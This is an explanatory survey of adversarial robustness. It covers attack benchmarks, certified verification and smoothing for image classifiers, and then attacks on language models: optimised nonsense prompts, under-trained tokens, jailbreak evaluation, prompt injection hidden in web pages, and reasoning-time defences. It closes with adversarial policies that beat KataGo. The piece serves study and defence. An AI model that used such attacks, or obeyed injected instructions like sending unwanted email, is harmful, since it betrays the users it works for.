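Most people who test a network download an attack instead of writing one. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on nine networks, five trained on CIFAR-10 and four on ImageNet. Each attack could use up to 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per image, enough for about 1,000 steps of most attacks.

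They scored attacks by how small a change they needed. For each picture, the smallest successful change found by any of the attacks serves as the best known answer. Plotting accuracy against the budget then gives one falling curve for each attack and one for the best known answers. The score, called optimality, is

(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

where ρ is the clean accuracy, ε₀ the budget at which the best known answers bring accuracy to zero, A the area under the attack's curve up to ε₀, and A* the area under the best curve. If ρ is 0.9, ε₀ is 1, A* is 0.3 and A is 0.45, the optimality is 0.45/0.6, or 75 per cent.

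The same attack could score very differently depending on who had programmed it. One of AutoAttack's gradient attacks, set up for ℓ1 budgets on CIFAR-10, had an optimality of 90.9 per cent in its original version and 26 per cent in a popular library called ART. By default, ART restarted the attack from five random points instead of one, and it ran out of queries before it had tried the smaller budgets. On ImageNet, though, the original's optimality was 36.2 per cent for ℓ2 changes and 39.1 per cent for ℓ∞ changes, compared with 95.9 and 97 per cent for another library's version, which used a different loss by default. Testing also uncovered five programming errors, some of which made attacks crash.

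A badly programmed attack can make a network look more robust than it is, but never less robust. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn that people may deploy networks because of such results. The differences between attacks in their benchmark depend partly on its query limit, since an attack that uses queries inefficiently would do better with more of them. The best known answer is also only the best result from the attacks they tried. No single attack matched it on every network, which is a reason to combine several.

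### Proof by checking every case

A verifier can prove that no adversarial input exists within the budget, which a failed search cannot do. *Reluplex* (2017) presents a verifier for ReLU networks. If every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is one weighted sum and is easy to check. Each ReLU that could be either on or off within the budget doubles the number of cases, so 100 such units give up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, cases.

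*Reluplex* avoids most of this work by first letting the inputs and outputs of ReLUs be inconsistent, then fixing the inconsistencies one at a time. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that this method sometimes has to split a unit into two cases, but often does not. *Reluplex* analysed the networks in a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft, which were about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle.

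No verifier is likely to be fast on every network. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, recount how Katz and colleagues proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, by connecting it to the problem of whether a logical formula can be true. The idea is that a ReLU network can calculate such a formula. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not c" is 1 − c. Then "a or b or not c" is

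1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

which is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 otherwise. Adding up the results for all the clauses of a formula gives the number that hold, and a few more ReLUs can force each input to be close to 0 or 1. Asking whether any allowed input brings the total up to the number of clauses is the same as asking whether the formula can be true. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle, and nobody knows a method that is.

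### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation needs less computation than exact verification because it only calculates lower and upper bounds on each unit's value, one layer at a time. If a picture has two values, a and b, both 0.5, and an attacker may change each by up to 0.1, both lie between 0.4 and 0.6. If the next layer computes u = a + b and v = a − b, then u lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and v between −0.2 and 0.2. If the lower bound on the correct class's final score is above the upper bound for every other class, no change within the attacker's limit can alter the answer.

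The bounds are valid but loose. If a later unit computes u + v, the intervals allow anything from 0.6 to 1.4, but u + v equals 2a, which can only be between 0.8 and 1.2. The method bounds u and v separately, so it allows a to be high in one and low in the other. This slack tends to grow from layer to layer. When the final intervals overlap, the method can't show whether the network is robust.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found that interval bounds are often weak for ordinary networks but become tight if training lowers the worst loss the intervals allow, because the network learns weights that suit the method.

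On simple images, this kind of training can make it possible to measure a network's robustness almost exactly. Of the nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested, the one that did best under AutoAttack had been trained for provable guarantees. It kept 93.96 per cent accuracy under the attack, and a verifier proved at least 93.32 per cent, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.64 points. Larger networks are harder to certify, and in 2026 *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* still used a seven-layer convolutional network, in line with other recent work on certified training.

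### Networks that cannot change quickly

A designer can also build a network whose output provably cannot change fast. A function has a Lipschitz constant of L if moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most L times as much. If a classifier's vector of scores has this property for ℓ2 distances, no change shorter than

(highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2)

can alter its answer. The √2 is there because an attacker can lower one score while raising another. With L = 1 and a lead of 0.8, for example, the answer is safe up to a distance of 0.57. Calculating this takes one run of the network.

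Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid L for the whole network, but for an ordinary network it is usually far too large to be useful. Thirty layers that can each double a distance give a bound of about a billion. Designers therefore use layers with a constant of 1, for example by restricting the weights to matrices that rotate a list of numbers without stretching it. They also train for a large lead, because even with a small constant, tiny leads give certificates close to zero.

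Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this approach up to two billion weights in *LipNeXt*. They replaced convolutions with a step that shifts some activations by one position, which leaves distances unchanged. Hu and colleagues note that the gains from making such networks larger had previously levelled off quickly. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), Lipschitz methods also give the best certified results on CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. These methods do not suit standard transformers, because the attention step has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those of convolutional networks, although transformers are among the most robust networks under attack.

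### Proof by adding noise

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, however large. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. Lecuyer and colleagues first proved a guarantee for this method, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the exact guarantee. Let σ be the standard deviation of the normally distributed noise, and suppose the original classifier answers "cat" for a share p of the noisy copies. The argument for two classes is as follows.

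1. An attacker shifts the picture by a change δ. This shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ.
2. All we know about the original classifier is that it answers "cat" on a share p of the old cloud. The worst possible classifier would put all its other answers where the shift adds the most copies, as far as possible in the direction of δ.
3. That classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the picture, where Φ⁻¹(p) is again the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies.
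4. A shift of length ‖δ‖ brings the centre of the cloud that much closer to the boundary. The majority remains "cat" until the centre reaches it.

So the answer cannot change for any δ shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 1.16. If p is 0.9 instead, R is about 0.64. The guarantee holds for any original classifier, even one with adversarial examples next to every picture. R is also the largest radius that p alone can guarantee, because the classifier in step 3 would change its answer just beyond R.

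A radius of 1.16 is more than twice the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, but it doesn't cover the usual ℓ∞ budget, which allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to about 1.74. Covering those changes would require a p of about 99.98 per cent at the same noise level, or a σ of 0.75 at a p of 99 per cent. That σ is three quarters of the brightness range, and heavier noise makes the pictures harder to classify.

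Nobody can calculate p exactly, so a program estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the most common answer and another 100,000 to estimate a lower bound on p, with at most a 0.1 per cent chance of a false certificate. This took 15 seconds for each CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds for each ImageNet one on a graphics card of the time. Sampling also limits the radius R, which can be at most about 3.8σ even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer. A million copies would raise this limit only to about 4.4σ.

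The original classifier has to be trained on noisy pictures because it would otherwise do badly on them. The program declines to answer when the votes are too close, so an attacker may be able to stop it answering by splitting the vote with a change slightly shorter than R, without making it give a wrong answer.

### Certified and measured accuracy

The table shows both the accuracy that researchers have proved and the accuracy they measured under the strongest attacks they tried. All budgets are ℓ2, and accuracy is in per cent.

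| Images | Budget | Network | Evidence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | LipNeXt | Proof | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | LipNeXt | Proof | 92.7 | 68.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | LipNeXt | Proof | 92.7 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | MeanSparse | Attack | 95.51 | 87.28 |
| ImageNet | 1 | LipNeXt | Proof | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| ImageNet | 1 | Smoothing, 2019 | Proof, 99.9% confidence | 57 | 37 |
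| ImageNet | 2 | Smoothing, 2019 | Proof, 99.9% confidence | 57 | 19 |
| ImageNet | 2 | Wang and colleagues' largest | Attack | 83.9 | 70.4 |

The proved figures are far lower, but the attack figures may still be right, because the rows describe different networks and those built for proof give up accuracy to make the proof possible. Part of the gap may also come from adversarial examples that the attacks missed, though there is no way to tell how much for a network that nobody can certify.

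The 2019 smoothing results on ImageNet at a budget of 1 are still well above LipNeXt's, but LipNeXt's certificates are certain and need one run of the network instead of 100,000. Newer smoothing methods improve on those 2019 results. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that the best ImageNet certificates come from methods that use a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, and that its own method is less accurate but 9 to 12 times faster. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) trains a second network to choose the noise level, which took 63 hours on eight graphics cards for ImageNet.

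An ℓ2 certificate also covers some ℓ∞ changes. Moving every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by nearly two brightness steps makes a change of ℓ2 length 0.42, so LipNeXt's 55.8 per cent also holds for an ℓ∞ budget just under 2/255, about a quarter of the usual budget.

A certificate proves only that the network's answer is stable, so the answer may still be wrong. As Brau and colleagues point out, if a network is confidently wrong about a picture, its certificate guarantees that it will stay wrong for every small change. Certified accuracy therefore counts only certified pictures that the network also labels correctly, which testers can check on a labelled test set but a user cannot check on a new picture. The proof also covers only changes within its stated budget, and does not extend to a rotated picture or one with coloured patterns laid over it.

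### Smoothing in high dimension

The gap between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets widens as pictures get larger. A certificate of ℓ2 radius R guarantees only an ℓ∞ budget of R/√n, where n is the number of values in the picture. To cover the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, R must be about 6.1. If p is 99 per cent, this requires a σ of about 2.6, which makes the typical noise on each value more than twice the whole brightness range. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, σ must be about 1.6.

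Cohen and colleagues reply that larger pictures can also tolerate more noise. If each pixel of a 56 by 56 picture becomes a 4 by 4 block, averaging the 16 pixels of a block cuts the noise to a quarter. The classifier can then withstand four times as much noise, so R grows by a factor of four. But √n grows by the same factor, so the certificate covers the same ℓ∞ budget as before. A noise level of 2.6 on a full-sized ImageNet picture is therefore comparable to 0.65 on a 56 by 56 one, which is still more than they used for their certificates at a radius of 1 or 2.

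Changing the shape of the noise does not seem to remove the problem. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) mentions a series of negative results for smoothing. Researchers have proved that, for ℓ∞ budgets and a wide range of noise distributions, the radius shrinks as the dimension grows if the certificate uses only the class probabilities. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) tries to avoid this by also measuring the probabilities under a second kind of noise, which rules out some of the worst-case classifiers that the standard proof has to allow for.

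## Do language models and superhuman systems have the same weakness?

Image classifiers are convenient to study because pixel values can change in small steps, a tight limit on the change preserves the picture's meaning, and people mostly agree on the right label, but text has none of these advantages.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. The model looks up each token's embedding, which is a list of numbers, and uses the embeddings to calculate the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To write an answer, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

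### Searching over words

An optimiser can calculate a gradient for an embedding as easily as for a pixel. But a pixel's brightness can change from 100 to 101, while a token can only be replaced by another token, which changes its whole embedding at once. The gradient predicts the effect of small changes, and even the nearest token may be too far away for the prediction to hold. Search programs therefore use the gradient only to suggest replacements, then run the model to find out which ones help. They can't test every possible input, because a 20-token input from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 10⁹⁰ possible versions.

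Much of a language model's resistance to automated search seems to come from its vocabulary rather than its network. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let an attacker choose embeddings directly, which is unrealistic, to try to make OpenAI's reasoning models get arithmetic problems wrong. When the embeddings' length was unlimited, a few of them made the attack succeed almost every time, but they grew to more than 1,000 times the length of ordinary embeddings. Capping the length at the average for real tokens weakened the attack, but it still worked with enough embeddings.

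Automated search works poorly on language models, which makes them harder to test. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, report that automated attacks usually succeed well under 100 per cent of the time even on undefended models, and that human testers still do better. When an unlimited attack on an image model fails, that is a sign that the defence is hiding its gradient, but the same failure on a language model isn't a useful sign because unlimited automated attacks often fail anyway.

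### When nobody can define a wrong answer

Text also has no good counterpart to the perturbation budget. Adding the single word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word without changing the meaning. For some failures, the original text doesn't matter. For example, optimised text can defeat the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and developers want the model to refuse those requests however they are worded.

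Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that adversarial problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate for language models than for image models, and that another decade of work may produce little progress.

A successful attack on a language model is hard to define when the attacker can enter any text. If a user types in a harmful passage and asks for a copy, a model that repeats it has not revealed a new weakness, so someone has to decide which successes count. "Harmful" also has no formal definition.

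The best defences for images do not carry over to language models without a definition of which inputs are allowed. Adversarial training needs a search that comes close to the worst allowed input, and a certificate needs a bounded set of inputs to cover. Developers instead train language models against known attacks or add separate filters, and nobody can calculate how much security this gives.

Another language model usually judges the answers. Many judges count any answer other than a refusal as harmful, even if it wouldn't help anyone do harm. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can get a nearly perfect score while missing everything the judge misses. Testers also have to check that the model is still useful, because a model that refuses every request is safe but useless. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be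 unable to repeat a result.

These difficulties are less severe in some settings. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that a model reads while working for a user. Whether the attack succeeded can then be a factual question, such as whether the model sent an email it should not have, but the attacker can still write anything.

Rando and colleagues also discuss objections to their position. One is that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. Another is that preventing a fixed behaviour is easier than classifying every picture correctly, since a model should never explain how to build explosives, whereas a classifier has to answer "guacamole" for some pictures and not for others. They answer that the same knowledge can take so many forms that "never" is hard to define or test. Some developers think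 that several layers of filters and secrecy will make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues agree that these layers protect users, but object that they also keep outsiders from testing the system properly. Newer models are harder to attack, but they reply that this may be progress on typical attacks, with little change in the worst case.

They recommend that researchers who want to understand the problem, rather than expose a dangerous flaw in a product, work on narrow questions with formal definitions. Schwinn and colleagues independently proposed much the same in 2025. They point out that current tests mix up a model's stability under attack with its developer's choices. For example, some tests count copying protected text as a security failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. They propose measuring each kind of harm separately, using models that anyone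 can download, and comparing attacks and defences on shared leaderboards. They intend this to complement broader testing, since a model can pass a narrow test and still fail in use.

### Tokens the model has hardly seen

Some text makes language models fail even though nobody optimised it to do so. Developers often build a model's vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another. The vocabulary-building program repeatedly merges common neighbouring pieces into longer tokens, so a string that is frequent in the first collection gets its own token even if it hardly occurs in the second. Land and Bartolo (2024) studied these under-trained tokens in *Fishing for Magikarp*. The best known is "SolidGoldMagikarp".

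Many language models have separate embeddings for reading and writing tokens. If a token never appears in the training text, nothing corrects its reading embedding, which stays close to its small starting value or shrinks towards zero. Similarly, nothing corrects an image classifier's weights in directions where the training pictures never vary.

Land and Bartolo used prompts that would lead a model to repeat a token, and counted the token as under-trained if its probability never reached 1 per cent. Typically 0.1 to 1 per cent of the vocabulary was under-trained by this test. Among the roughly 1,000 most suspicious tokens in each model, 200 were under-trained in GPT-J, which borrowed its vocabulary from the older GPT-2, and 10 in GPT-NeoX, whose vocabulary came from its own training data. You would expect this difference if the problem comes from a mismatch between the text used to build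 the vocabulary and the text used to train the model.

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of such tokens in models as recent as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. The researchers also had models repeat every token in their vocabulary, spell it and count its characters. Llama-3.1-8B failed at least one of these tests on 17.17 per cent of tokens, and Qwen3.8-27B on 11.86 per cent. These figures are not comparable with Land and Bartolo's, because a model can miscount the letters of a word it has seen often.

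One example is "fortawesome", which is a single token. A model asked about it described a game about building forts, but when asked about "fort awesome", with a space, it correctly described an icon library. The proposed remedy replaces a failing token with shorter tokens that spell out the same text. Across ten models, this fixed an average of 85.10 per cent of the failing tokens and caused no new failures among the others. The text and the weights stayed the same, so most of these failures must come from the token itself and not from the string it stands for.

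### Meaningless strings with chosen effects

An optimiser can also build a string that looks like nonsense but makes a model write a sentence chosen in advance. Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, searched for 20-token strings that would make four open models produce target text from Wikipedia, news headlines and company emails. Between 13 and 71 per cent of the strings produced the target exactly, depending on the model and the type of text. For targets of up to ten tokens the figure reached 91 per cent on one model, and for targets of more than 22 tokens it fell below 20 per cent.

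The strings are not entirely random. One that made a model write a sentence about a retired footballer contained "Wikipedia" and "Ball official". They are also fragile, and fewer than 20 per cent still worked after Cherepanova and Zou removed a single token. But deleting one token in 20 is a far larger change than nudging a pixel, so this may not be a real difference from adversarial pictures, which tend to fill broad regions of input space.

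Other searches look for a nonsense string that has the same effect as an ordinary prompt. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) measured the match by the KL divergence between the answers the two prompts produce. The nonsense strings matched the original prompts more closely than GPT-4's readable reconstructions did. Many also worked on other models, including commercial ones, so language models, like image models, evidently share some of the patterns that these searches exploit.

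The searches seem to favour tokens that a model has learned poorly. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, found that optimised prompts use rarer tokens than natural ones do, and suggest that under-trained tokens give the search a stronger signal. A simple classifier could distinguish the two kinds of prompt using a small number of the model's activations. But in most layers, setting those activations to zero disrupted natural prompts about as much as optimised ones, so the activations are not a mechanism specific to optimised prompts. The classifier has also not been tested on prompts designed to evade it, and many detectors for adversarial images failed once attackers took them into account.

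### Pictures bring the pixels back

Many language models now accept images. A network converts the image into embeddings, which the model processes together with the text embeddings. An attacker with a copy of the model can use projected gradient ascent on the pixels, as with an image classifier. The search is continuous again, and the image may produce embeddings that no text could.

Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's o1 on pictures that other researchers had altered to fool Google's Bard, changing each pixel by up to 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet limit. They had also fooled OpenAI's GPT-4V 45 per cent of the time, although the attack was not designed for it. o1 classified more of the pictures correctly when it reasoned for longer, but it also improved on the unaltered versions, so part of the gain was ordinary accuracy. Nobody had optimised the pictures against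 o1, so they are a weak test of its robustness.

### Do larger models hold up better?

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, avoided having to define harm by giving models tasks with a definite right answer, such as recognising spam or judging whether a film review is positive. The attack added a few optimised tokens to the end of the text. On film reviews, it fooled the smallest model, with 7.6 million weights, almost every time, and the largest, with about 12 billion, less than 20 per cent of the time. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. When models compared the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

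Size helped more consistently when Howe and colleagues added adversarial training. Larger models needed fewer examples to learn to resist attacks, though each example took more computation. If attacker and defender both doubled their computation, the attacker gained at every size tested. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and they suggest that the defender could eventually gain the advantage. That suggestion extrapolates beyond the models they tested, the largest of which are small by current standards.

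Size may help only once a model has a basic level of skill. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) tested 21 models that had to learn a task from examples in the prompt, some of them with wrong labels. Models with below 70 per cent accuracy on correct labels tolerated almost no wrong ones. Above that level, larger models usually tolerated more.

For recent models, the evidence comes mostly from faults that nobody optimised. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on long office tasks and software-tool tasks, introducing one fault at a time, such as a missing detail, an irrelevant document or a wrong description of a tool. Every model did worse, and the average score fell by 21.8 per cent on the office tasks and 26.4 per cent on the tool tasks. More capable models' scores tended to fall less, but the link was weak and, with only ten models, could be due to chance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro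 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are one point apart on a general index of capability, yet Pro's score on the office tasks fell by 4.4 per cent and Flash's by 46.6 per cent. A search for the most damaging fault would presumably have lowered all ten models' scores further.

### Does more reasoning help?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and developers can control how much they write. Zaremba and colleagues gave o1-preview and o1-mini arithmetic problems along with an attacker's text designed to make them give a particular wrong answer. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the attack's success rate usually fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. Forty human testers who tried to make o1-preview break its rules needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest. But extra reasoning often gave no protection when it was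 unclear whether an answer broke the rules. The models had no adversarial training for these tasks, so they became more robust without the usual loss of ordinary accuracy.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar gains in open models. When they raised the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35 to 75 per cent. The prompts had told the model to ignore such instructions, and longer reasoning gave it more opportunity to apply that rule. The model's refusal rate for harmful requests hardly changed.

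The effect reversed when the researchers judged the reasoning itself instead of the final answer. If each reasoning token has at least a chance p of revealing something it shouldn't, the chance that this happens within L tokens is at least

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

With p at 1 in 10,000, the probability is about 1 per cent for 100 tokens and 80 per cent for 16,000. In the tests with injected instructions, the share of acceptable reasoning from one 14-billion-weight model fell from about 90 per cent to below 20 per cent over the same range. How much this matters depends on the attacker's aim. If a password appears in the visible reasoning, it has leaked, but an injected instruction may do no harm if the model mentions it and then ignores it.

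*Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) reports similarly mixed results for nine reasoning models put under pressure over several rounds of conversation. Most held to their answers much better than ordinary models did, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine.

In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) had models shop in simulated online stores that promoted some products over the one that best met the customer's request. Across five families of models, the share of best purchases was 78.6 per cent without the promotion and 17.3 per cent with it. More reasoning raised the share for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 51.7 to 90.0 per cent in one store. In a larger version of that store, with 2,112 products on 88 pages, the same model at high effort bought the best product in 90.0 per cent of runs without promotion. With promotion,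 it did so in none of 50 runs, each time stopping at the first page and buying something acceptable. When a modified set-up made it write down the customer's aim before browsing and check its choice before buying, it succeeded in 80 per cent of runs. So the model was able to find the best product, but more reasoning did not ensure that it kept looking.

### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak opponent

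Failure is easy to define in the board game Go because a player either wins or loses. An attacker can also make only legal moves. KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any person, learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents solely to beat KataGo. Each opponent played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network for the move it would play in any position, but had no access to the weights, so it could not compute gradients.

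The first opponent got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo searched very little or not at all. The researchers added a rule that prevented the mistake and trained a new opponent, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won over 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and 72 per cent when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Training it took less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

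The opponent loses to amateur Go players but beats KataGo, a program that beats professionals. Its strategy also worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts have learned to use it. KataGo's average strength was therefore almost no guide to how it would do against an opponent that searches for its mistakes.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had added positions with such rings to its training games. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to train against each other. For the third, they trained a new program with a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network, in case the convolutional design had caused the blind spot. The table shows how often new or retrained opponents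 beat each defended program. "Search" is the number of positions the program examined per move, and about 64 is enough for KataGo to be superhuman.

| Defence | Opponent | Search | Opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 version | New trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 version | New kind of ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
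| Nine rounds of training | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Same newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks take more computation, and more search helped the defender, much as more reasoning helps a language model. But each defended program learned to handle the rings it was trained on and still lost to new ones that a human player would find no harder. After KataGo trained on the added positions, the original opponent never beat it, but retraining that opponent with 8 per cent of the computation spent on the defence brought its win rate back to 92 per cent.

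The vision transformer result rules out the convolutional design as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is a cause, since a program that only plays copies of itself may rarely see the positions it misjudges. They think full protection may be possible if a program trains against enough different attacks. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.
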